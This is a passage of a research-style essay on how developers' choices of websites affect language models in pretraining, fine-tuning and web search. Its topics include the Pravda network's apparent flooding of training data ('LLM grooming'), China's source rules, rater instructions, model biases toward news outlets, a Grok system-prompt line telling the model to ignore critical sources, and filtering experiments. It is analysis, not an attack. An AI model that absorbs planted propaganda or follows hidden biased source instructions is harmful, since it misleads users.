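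They advise developers to clean sanitized content out of training data. A blocklist could do that for the 326 domains. But ordinary users of mainland platforms write under the same controls, and blocking every site that operates under Chinese law would remove most of what people in mainland China have written online. A filter also can't restore what a censor deleted. If the problem is that simplified Chinese has too little text about the camps, a developer would have to add some, for example by converting traditional Chinese pages into simplified characters, which software can do fairly reliably.

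### Whether the Pravda network targets training data

State newspapers presumably write for people, but the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, may write mainly for AI models. Bergmanis and colleagues cite investigations suggesting that it aims to flood training data, a tactic that researchers call "LLM grooming". The evidence for that motive is circumstantial and does not show whether the tactic works.

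To show that it works, Bergmanis and colleagues cite a NewsGuard audit from March 2025, in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard chose 15 stories that the network had spread and asked the chatbots about each in three ways, including as a user who wants the false version. The figure therefore measures how often chatbots fail when asked about these particular falsehoods, sometimes with bad intent. NewsGuard sells AI companies data that would help them block such sites.

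Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study published later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers attribute these cases to data voids, subjects with so few reliable pages that a chatbot finds little except propaganda. In their view, the network benefits from these gaps and hasn't managed to corrupt the models.

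Both audits tested finished chatbots, many of which search the web while answering. A link to a Pravda article in an answer shows that the search found the article, not that the model trained on it. Waight and colleagues' completion test would be more direct. The tester gives a model without web access the first half of a phrase that only the Pravda network uses and checks whether the model completes it.

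The network is also small relative to Common Crawl, which fetches about 36 billion pages a year. Even if the crawl had fetched each of the network's 3.6 million articles once, they would make up 0.01% of that total, and Common Crawl's limits on low-ranked domains would keep most of them out. The articles could make up a larger share of the text in small languages. If they were spread evenly over 40 languages, each language would get 90,000, equal to about 1% of the number of Latvian pages in FineWeb2 but 18% of the number of Maltese pages.

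Blocking the network's domains removes little that anyone would miss, so it is justified whichever audit is right. But the data-void explanation suggests a problem with TildeOpen's other filter, which removes Russian text about war and geopolitics. This leaves a gap in the model's Russian data on the same subjects the network writes about. If someone later connects the model to a search engine, it will have less background knowledge to counter the claims on a Pravda page.

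### China's rule on sources, and the censor's toolkit

The Chinese government regulates sources as well. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, tells developers to assess a source before they collect data from it. They may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information", which includes pornography and gambling, and also content that subverts state power, undermines national unity or harms the nation's honour. The document led to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

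By the inequality in the first section, dropping a whole source when 5% of it is forbidden treats keeping a forbidden page as 19 times as bad as losing a permitted one. The Japanese developers in the second section were stricter, dropping hosts when 0.5% of the pages contained a harmful expression. The definition of forbidden content, rather than the threshold, makes the Chinese rule an instrument of censorship. A foreign newspaper's Chinese edition that reports often on Xinjiang and Tiananmen could easily exceed 5%, while the *People's Daily* is unlikely to.

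The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building a database of sensitive keywords, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*. The *People's Daily* has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares models on 145 political questions and reports that Chinese models refused more often than others, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. It is unclear how much of this comes from filtered training data, because Chinese regulators reportedly also require companies to prepare thousands of questions that a model must refuse.

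Ball and Hackemann use these cases to argue more broadly that methods for removing harmful content work for any definition of harm, so whoever sets the definition decides whether the result is safety or censorship. Filtering before pretraining takes the most money and access, but it also has the deepest effect, since a model can't easily reproduce information that was missing from its training data. The two want researchers to consider misuse rather than stop their work, and they call for better auditing and a choice of competing models.

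The argument has limited force when applied to website lists, because blocking a domain requires no research and censors did it long before language models existed. TildeOpen's filter also doesn't clearly meet their definition of misuse, which requires that it violate human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see what was done. TildeOpen's developers published their steps, and Russian speakers can use other models.

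Their legal defence is less reassuring, because a developer in Beijing could also call the 5% rule a legal obligation and not an editorial choice. A better defence of the EU's list is that it names each outlet publicly and that outlets can challenge their listing in court, as RT France did, unsuccessfully, in 2022. Under the Chinese rule, each company judges sources against broad categories, and a site may never learn that it was rejected.

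The argument is stronger for classifiers that recognise a point of view. TildeOpen's topic filter removed dissenting Russian text because it didn't distinguish opposition to the war from support for it. A better classifier could separate the two and keep the dissenting text, but a censor could swap the labels and use the same classifier to remove only that text.

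## Source judgments in fine-tuning and web search

Developers keep choosing between websites after pretraining. They pick pages for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller, selected dataset that shapes how a model answers, and they tell raters which citations to reward. They also give chatbots search tools that can skip or favour particular sites. Most chatbots run on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message, which can name sources to trust or ignore.

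### Sites chosen for instruction data

Instruction data pair requests with suitable answers. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected 10 million question-and-answer pairs from the web and left most decisions about sites to language models. They trained a small classifier on 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and used it to find similar pages in Common Crawl. They then grouped these pages by domain, dropped domains with 1,000 pages or fewer, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 pick the domains likely to contain exercises. It picked about 50,000 of roughly 600,000.

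Pages from the rejected domains then served as bad examples for a second classifier, so GPT-3.5's rejection of one site also counted against similar pages elsewhere. GPT-4 filtered the domains again, leaving 18 million pages. FineWeb-Edu also relies on a language model's judgments, but of individual pages rather than whole domains. By the team's own measure, the selection worked well, as a small Mistral model went from 11% to 37% on a set of mathematics problems.

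People who write fine-tuning data sometimes work from a list of sites they can use and sites they must avoid. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet from Surge AI, a company whose workers helped train Anthropic's model Claude. The spreadsheet named more than 120 sites that the workers could use, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and over 50 that they had to avoid, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Reddit and Stanford University.

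The list allowed Harvard and barred Stanford, so it probably wasn't based on reliability. The article's suggested explanation, that the barred sites posed copyright or licensing problems, is plausible but unconfirmed. Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge AI reportedly drew up on its own. If so, a contractor decided which sources could shape Claude's training answers, and Anthropic could not have documented that decision.

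### Raters and the citations they reward

In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's contractors compared pairs of answers that a version of GPT-3 had written after searching the web with Bing. The contractors rated how trustworthy the references were and marked which claims were supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge. They then chose the better answer, treating unsupported information as the most important fault. A second model learned from about 16,000 of these choices to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model scored highest.

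Training used only the contractors' final choice between answers, not their ratings of individual sources, so the system could learn their views of sources only from the answers they preferred. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, and contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues write that they made "difficult judgment calls" about trustworthiness and don't expect everyone to agree with them. They also warn that the method rewards a model for citing whatever raters find convincing, even if those citations misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

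The team removed reddit.com and quora.com from the search results. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum, and the team wanted to stop the model from copying the answers posted there. The same company, OpenAI, had earlier used Reddit users' votes as a guide to quality when choosing GPT-2's training pages, but its reason for blocking the site was unrelated.

Raters can also judge a citation without judging its source. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), raters assessed whether an answer was plausible and whether the quoted passage supported it, but a page with false information can support a false answer.

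Some newer systems replace the human rater with a language model. To train the research agent described in *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model gives 0, ½ or 1 for each item in a list of criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a weighted average of such scores:

$$R_{\text{rubric}}=\frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here *s*ᵣ is the judge's score for criterion *r* and *w*ᵣ is that criterion's weight. A separate, smaller reward covers the quality of citations. If one of five equally weighted criteria requires official sources, a report that relies on local newspapers loses a fifth of the rubric reward, even if the newspapers are accurate. If the judge model also gives higher scores to reports that cite certain outlets, training can pass that preference on to the model being trained.

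### Asking models to rate news sites

Yang and Menczer (2023) measured such preferences directly in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The 2025 version of their paper covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and 7,523 news sites. Each model was given only a site's domain name and asked to return a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. Yang and Menczer compared these scores with the combined human expert ratings compiled by Lin and colleagues.

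All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. On these, the rank correlation between two models was 0.79 on average, but between a model and the experts it was only 0.50. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they trained on many of the same descriptions of news outlets. This also limits what a developer gains by polling several models. If *k* models each have a correlation of *r* with the experts and *c* with each other, their average has a correlation with the experts of

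$$R_k=\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With *r* = 0.50 and *c* = 0.79, nine models together reach about 0.55, and no number of similar models would get beyond 0.56. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Model ratings are a cheap alternative to the ones NewsGuard offers AI developers, but models have the least information about obscure sites, for which developers most need a substitute.

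Yang and Menczer then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. For 2,683 sites with a measured American audience, they subtracted the experts' score from the model's and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when given the Republican identity, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when given the Democratic one. With the Independent identity, four models had a significant liberal lean and five did not. Without any identity, seven of the nine leaned left.

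This lean is measured against the experts' scores, so it adds to any lean in those scores. If expert raters are unfair to conservative outlets, the models are more unfair still. The study reports the lean as t-statistics, which depend on the number of sites as well as the size of the gap, so they are better evidence that the lean exists than of its size. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

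How the models arrive at a score is less clear. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check and found that the models associate credibility with particular words. That could be a weakness, since Gururangan and colleagues found that unreliable outlets write in the style of news.

### Preferences among named outlets

A model may favour an outlet even when nobody asks it to rate outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. If the models judged only content, they would choose each outlet in about half of its comparisons. The larger models had strong preferences and ranked the outlets similarly, while the smaller ones were closer to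 indifferent.

The researchers repeated the test with real articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Most models preferred articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, so right-leaning articles did better under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

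Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped and sometimes made the skew worse. A more specific instruction worked better in the team's shopping test. When prompted to look for a low price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. A developer who wants a model to judge articles by content alone would probably do better to hide the outlets' names than to ask the model to be fair.

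Khan and colleagues don't identify the cause of these preferences. Fine-tuning may be part of the cause, since two models fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained version of Meta's Llama had markedly different preferences. The team also counted how often outlets' names occur with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora. The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News had high counts and low rankings, while CNN and the BBC had the reverse. Attributing any of these preferences to a website blocklist would be a guess.

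Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided real outlets' reputations by inventing the sources. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, each from a different source, and measured how the probability of an answer changed when the sources' names appeared:

$$SP=P(A\mid \text{sources named})-P(A\mid \text{no sources named})$$

A positive value means that naming the sources made answer *A* more likely. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Because the agencies were fictional, the test can't show whether the models distinguish an independent statistics office from a propaganda ministry. A model that applied this general preference to real governments could favor state sources even though no developer intended it.

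Repeating the less trusted source's information could reverse the preference for the more trusted source. Networks such as Pravda publish the same claims on many sites, so several copies in a set of search results may outweigh one better source. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further fine-tuning, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

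The speaker's nationality also affects whether models agree with a statement. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports that four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to Chinese people. The drop was especially large in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner.

### Domain lists at search time

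Developers publish the controls customers can use to select sources. A business that builds a product on Claude can give its search tool a list of either permitted or blocked domains, but not both in one request, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Each entry covers all subdomains, so blocking example.com would exclude Anna's soup blog, described in the second section, along with Ben's fiction. According to the Korean version of Anthropic's documentation, the business can also set a list for its whole organisation, which a single request can narrow but not widen.

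Support for these lists varies by provider. Posit, a software company, notes that its programming library supports lists of permitted domains for OpenAI and Claude, and lists of blocked domains for Claude and Google. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts a list of excluded domains for Anthropic and xAI but silently ignores it for OpenAI. A school that blocked a site through OpenRouter and later switched from Claude to an OpenAI model could therefore see the site in search results again, with no error message.

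A customer's list doesn't show what a company's own chatbot excludes by default. Yang and Menczer point to leaked system prompts that suggest some chatbots are told to weigh the credibility of sources when searching, but the companies had not confirmed the prompts. Researchers can also count the sources chatbots cite, as *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) did for the news citations of three companies' search models.

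| Company | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The remaining citations went to centrist outlets. (The paper seems to have swapped the centrist shares for Google and Perplexity, because Google's three shares add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%.)

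Right-leaning outlets are almost absent, but the citations alone don't show why. The reason could be a hidden list, the model's preferences, the underlying search engine's ranking, or the supply of articles on the subjects people asked about. A preference for reliable sites could also produce part of the skew, since right-leaning American outlets have lower NewsGuard scores on average. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that the sources cited by OpenAI's search models tended to be left-leaning and to have high NewsGuard scores, which fits this explanation.

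### Grok's instruction to ignore sources

In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made it without asking anyone at the company (Fortune, 2025). He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said xAI had reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

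The wording of the instruction and its removal are well documented. The account of who added it, and why, rests on the company's word.

The instruction excluded sources by what they claimed about Musk and Trump, which a blocklist of domains could not have done. It was also ambiguous. If "source" meant a single page, a newspaper's other articles would remain available. If it meant an outlet, the model would have had to ignore most large news organisations. On either reading, a user who asked who spreads misinformation would get an answer drawn only from sources that didn't accuse either man of it.

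*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that a later version of the prompt, from July 2025, told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. This time the instruction cast doubt on a whole class of sources without naming any. The users' accusation of a rightward tilt does not measure how the new wording affected Grok's answers.

### How quickly each choice can be undone

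| Choice | Who can reverse it | What the reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's search list | the customer | a changed setting |
| A system prompt | the company that runs the chatbot | an edited text |
| Fine-tuning data or instructions to raters | the model's developer | another round of fine-tuning |
| Exclusion from pretraining | the model's developer | a new model, or further training on the missing pages |

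Anyone with an open model's weights and enough computing power can also do the further training, but they still need the missing pages, which may no longer be online.

A change at one stage doesn't undo a choice made at another. If a customer blocks a news site in the search tool, the model keeps whatever it learned from that site in pretraining. Unblocking a site lets the model read its pages during a search, but the model may still favour other outlets when it chooses among the results. Changing that preference takes more training, which can also alter other things. With the correction for repetition that Schuster and colleagues tested, models lost up to 27.5% of their original source preferences.

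When a choice of sources is easy to reverse, it is also easy to make without review. According to Babuschkin, one employee could change which sources Grok used, and xAI reversed the change because users could read the system prompt and complained. If a company changes a default search list it hasn't published, users can't read the list to find the change. Researchers who study a chatbot's citations need to record the date and settings of every search, since the same question may lead to different sites the next day.

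## What removing sources does to the trained model

Leaving a website out of the training data may not change the model's answers, and studies of whether it does vary in strength. The strongest evidence comes from training two models from the start on data that differ only in the filter, then giving both the same tests. Training a finished model further on chosen sources takes less computation and can show that a model picks up a slant, but not what it would have been like without those sources. Comparing the opinions in a corpus with those of a model trained on it is the weakest design, because the two can match for other reasons.

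### Quality and toxicity filters in 2023

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used the strongest design. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, small by today's standards. For some, they filtered C4 with either Perspective, the toxicity classifier, or the quality classifier from Google's PaLM model, which favours text like Wikipedia and books. For others, they left out one part of the Pile at a time. They fine-tuned every model before testing it on question answering.

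| What they removed | Share of the corpus left | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| C4: lowest-quality pages, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| C4: lower-quality pages, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| C4: toxic pages, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| C4: the least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
| The Pile: Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8% |
| The Pile: books | 93% | −2.7% |
| The Pile: PubMed (biomedical papers) | 85% | −1.2% |
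| The Pile: Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3% |

Toxicity filtering made the models write less abuse but made them worse at recognising it. Quality filtering made them write more abuse, even though pages with high and low quality scores contain similar amounts of profanity. A developer who knows what a filter removes therefore can't safely predict how the model will change.

The last two rows are more relevant to website lists, because leaving out Wikipedia or PubMed is like blocklisting one large source. Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, while removing Wikipedia lowered scores on questions drawn from Wikipedia by only 1.3%, perhaps because other sites repeat much of its content.

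Some of the results are probably noise. For no obvious reason, the model without Wikipedia scored 7.2% higher on questions that researchers had altered to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

### Leaving out whole websites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, came closest to testing a source blocklist. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every site whose robots.txt file refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. For another model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for about 4% of the remaining tokens. Every model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, so text from other sites replaced what they had removed.

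| Sites left out | Average of ten tests | MMLU | Winogrande | *New York Times* questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 | 28.9 |
| Opted-out sites | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 | 27.5 |
| Opted-out sites and news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 | 27.3 |

The average scores are nearly the same. The largest difference is on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on the most text did worst on that test. This is probably due to chance, so these tests could also miss a real effect of a point or two.

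The last column shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. Fan and colleagues conclude that leaving the newspaper out deprives a model of specific knowledge. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the 1.4-point difference is about the size of the standard error of a single score ($\sqrt{0.28\times0.72/1000}\approx1.4\%$).

Text from the newspaper also remained in the corpus after the removal. Before it, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a *New York Times* page, and afterward 0.267% did. Because the removal also shrank the corpus, this means roughly 70% of the matching documents remained, many of them copies on other sites.

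Medical sites made a larger difference. The team took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites, and continued training it both with and without the medical sites among them. With those sites, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a test of health and science facts rose from 44.5 to 46.9. A model with less training showed no consistent gain. If longer training brings out such gaps, small experiments will underestimate how much a blocklist reduces a large model's performance.

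FineWeb-Edu already contains less news than an ordinary crawl, so removing publishers affected it less than it might have affected another dataset. The tests also measured only knowledge. They included political claims checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the model trained without news publishers did no worse on these, but the researchers did not prompt any model for opinions on policies or governments.

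### Adding 4chan to clean text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving out an abusive website makes a model less abusive. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model twice on each mixture.

Models produced more toxic output as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20%. But models trained on some 4chan text were easier to make less toxic afterwards. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minorities and other groups.

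| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity, while it writes, away from a direction associated with toxicity. It works best if that direction has little in common with the directions for other features. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the overlap for feature *i* as

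$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction of length 1 that represents the feature. An overlap of 0 means the feature is separate from all the others, and 1 means it coincides with one of them. In a tiny network with more features than dimensions, adding examples of a rare feature lowered that feature's overlap with the rest. The researchers infer that a model which has read almost no abuse represents it poorly, so suppressing abuse also disturbs other features. Simple classifiers applied to the larger models' internal activity supported this, since they recognised toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan.

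The benefit depends heavily on the treatment. It was less than two points with fine-tuning on example answers, a common way to turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A share of 10% is far more than a developer would get from one site by leaving it off a blocklist. Still, the experiment shows that dropping a message board, as the makers of the Japanese corpus did with 5ch.net, doesn't guarantee a better-behaved chatbot.

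### Removing a whole subject

Filtering training data can remove much of a model's knowledge of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on one hazardous scientific subject. Their filters used a word list and a classifier rather than a list of sites, and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Their scores on the hazardous subject were much lower, at the level of guessing in one form of the test, and mostly stayed low after further training on 300 million tokens about that subject.

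A filtered model could still answer questions if the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A developer who removes a subject from pretraining can therefore bring it back, intentionally or not, by giving the model a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why their filter worked while removing toxic text gives mixed results. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model can learn a tendency, such as abusiveness or willingness to help with a harmful request, from many kinds of text because it doesn't require precise knowledge.

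If they are right, blocking websites is more effective at removing a model's knowledge than at changing its attitudes. Nobody has tested either of these cases, but blocking the only sites that describe a prison camp could remove the camp from the model's knowledge, while blocking a few hundred propaganda sites might leave the model's view of the government that runs the camp almost unchanged.

### Further training on partisan text

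Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) measured political attitudes directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets, and the same three categories from Reddit. They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz, on a social and an economic scale that each run from −10 to 10.

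The models mostly moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on, but not far. Training on Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90. Training on news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model's scores to the extremes.

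Feng and colleagues also found that the choice of text affected how well versions of RoBERTa detected misinformation after fine-tuning. The original version reached 88.8% accuracy, the one trained on left-leaning news 88.6%, and the one trained on right-leaning news 86.5%. Left- and right-leaning versions each tended to catch more misinformation from outlets with the opposite leaning.

These shifts may be larger than a blocklist would cause. The models were trained on the partisan text last, with nothing else mixed in, whereas a blocklist removes a little text from a much larger dataset. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news has the same limitation. The Political Compass is also a crude measure, with vague statements and an undisclosed scoring method, so users may not notice any difference from a change of 0.6 on its 20-point scale.

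### Political text in open corpora

With models that others have already trained, researchers can only compare the training data with the models' answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) does this for three families of open models with different training data. The study used language models to sort samples of the data into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. The last column shows how closely the data's stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, correlate with those of the model trained on it.

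| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preferred answers | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

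A corpus's stance on each issue is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* is the number that oppose it. The models' stances come from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each presented in many wordings. The correlation between corpus and model stances is statistically significant for every corpus except the Pile.

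The correlations are high, but they don't show which data influenced which model. The pretraining corpora themselves correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. If a model correlates at *a* with its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at *b* with another one, the model's correlation with the other corpus can't be lower than

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.88, as for Falcon 2, and *b* = 0.96, the minimum is 0.71. That would barely be statistically significant with eight issues, even though the model had never trained on the other corpus. Any two English web corpora probably share the same broad leanings, so most English models will match most of those corpora.

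Ceron and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish cause, and they conclude that how developers filter a corpus has little effect on its overall political direction but does affect the strength of its stance on foreign and economic policy. If a reliability filter removed a tenth of Dolma 3's right-leaning documents and none of the left-leaning ones, the corpus would shrink by 0.2% and its left-to-right ratio would rise from 1.77 to 1.97, still below RefinedWeb's 2.27. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 lean the same way on most issues even though their corpora, Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb, differ by more than that, so the filter's effect would be hard to find in a model's answers.

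Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared eight models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents from five corpora and with surveys of the public. The models' answers were strongly related to the views in the corpora but not to the public's. One weakness is that Llama 3 rated the stance of the documents and was also among the models tested. If its own leanings influenced its ratings, its answers would appear closer to the corpora than they are. Another weakness is that most of the models were trained on data somewhat different from these corpora.

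The team found documents by searching for keywords, as did *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in C4. Keyword searches miss documents that discuss an issue in other words, and the choice of keywords can favour one side.

The two larger studies reached conflicting results on fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views and the data used to fine-tune them, while Ceron's team found correlations above 0.9. The studies used different models, issues and methods, so the conflict is hard to resolve.

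### Why the effect of one list is hard to isolate

Any experiment with a website blocklist is weakened when other sites carry copies of the blocked text. The *New York Times* passages survived on other sites, and Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state's wording outside government and news domains. A developer who blocks a news agency but not the hundreds of sites that reprint it has barely changed the data, and so would learn little about how much the agency's text matters.

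Later training can also hide the effect. Longpre and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces the effects of pretraining data without removing them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains less political text than its pretraining data, but that text is more lopsided. Someone comparing finished chatbots from two companies can't tell whether a difference comes from a blocklist, the fine-tuning data or one of many other choices.

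Even a clean comparison needs many training runs, because two models trained on identical data with different random starting points get slightly different scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher must train about

$$n\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

models of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is one point and the list changes a score by half a point, *n* is 63, or 126 models in all. Each of the 4chan models took up to 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 126 such runs would cost about $48,000.

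A university could afford that, but 126 models like those of O'Brien and colleagues would need roughly 190 times as much computation and cost about $9 million. Small models are a risky substitute because they may not show effects that appear in larger ones. Longpre and colleagues found that a one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test lowered the scores of their 1.5-billion-parameter models by an average of 0.41 points. The drop for 20-million-parameter models was only 0.08 points and not significant.

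### What a 0.73% cut can remove

The Toulouse list matched 0.73% of pages in RefinedWeb's test. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another Common Crawl pipeline, reports that the same list removed 0.26% of the tokens in a 2025 sample. For a corpus the size of FineWeb (15 trillion tokens), these shares come to about 110 billion and 39 billion tokens.

Either loss has a negligible effect on the model's general ability. A developer usually trains for a fixed number of tokens, so other text fills the gap. If the list removed no pages on some subject, that subject's share of the corpus would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.0073) ≈ 1.007, for example from 10% to 10.07%. Fan and colleagues removed about eleven times as large a share and saw no change in their averages.

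For a rare subject, the loss can be almost total. Let *f* be the share of all pages that the list removes, *q* the subject's share of all pages, and *s* its share of the removed pages. The list then removes this fraction of the subject's pages:

$$L=\frac{f\,s}{q}$$

Suppose the list removes 7.3 million pages from a corpus of a billion. If 10,000 pages in the corpus are about gay life in provincial France and 9,000 of them are on listed sites, the list removes 90% of the pages on that subject (*L* = 0.9). Yet those 9,000 pages are only 0.12% of everything it removes, and the other 99.88% could all be pornography that the developer wanted to exclude. An audit of 500 randomly chosen removed pages would probably include none on the subject.

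The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. In OSCAR, the list labelled pages from the gay magazine *Têtu* that made up only 0.002% of the corpus's French pages, and removing them would not measurably change the score on any general benchmark. Small languages are also vulnerable, especially those in which state media supply much of the text.

How much text a subject loses also depends on how many subjects the blocked outlets cover. According to Li, Haider and colleagues, Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. Blocking the Russian outlets would remove a little text from each of many well-covered subjects, while blocking the Ukrainian ones would remove more text about Ukraine, including much of the Ukrainian government's case on Crimea, unless other sites had copied it.

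Nobody knows how many pages a model needs to learn about a rare subject. The thousand pages left in the example might be enough if they cover the subject in detail, but useless if they only mention it in passing.

### Experiments nobody has published

There appears to be no published comparison of two models whose data differ only in the Toulouse list. FineWeb's developers tested it together with their language and quality filters. Several other comparisons are also missing:

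- No one has removed news sites below a NewsGuard score of 60 or 40 and then asked the models about politics. Fan's team removed news publishers whatever their reliability.
- No one has tested the removal of state media. TildeOpen's developers trained no comparison model.
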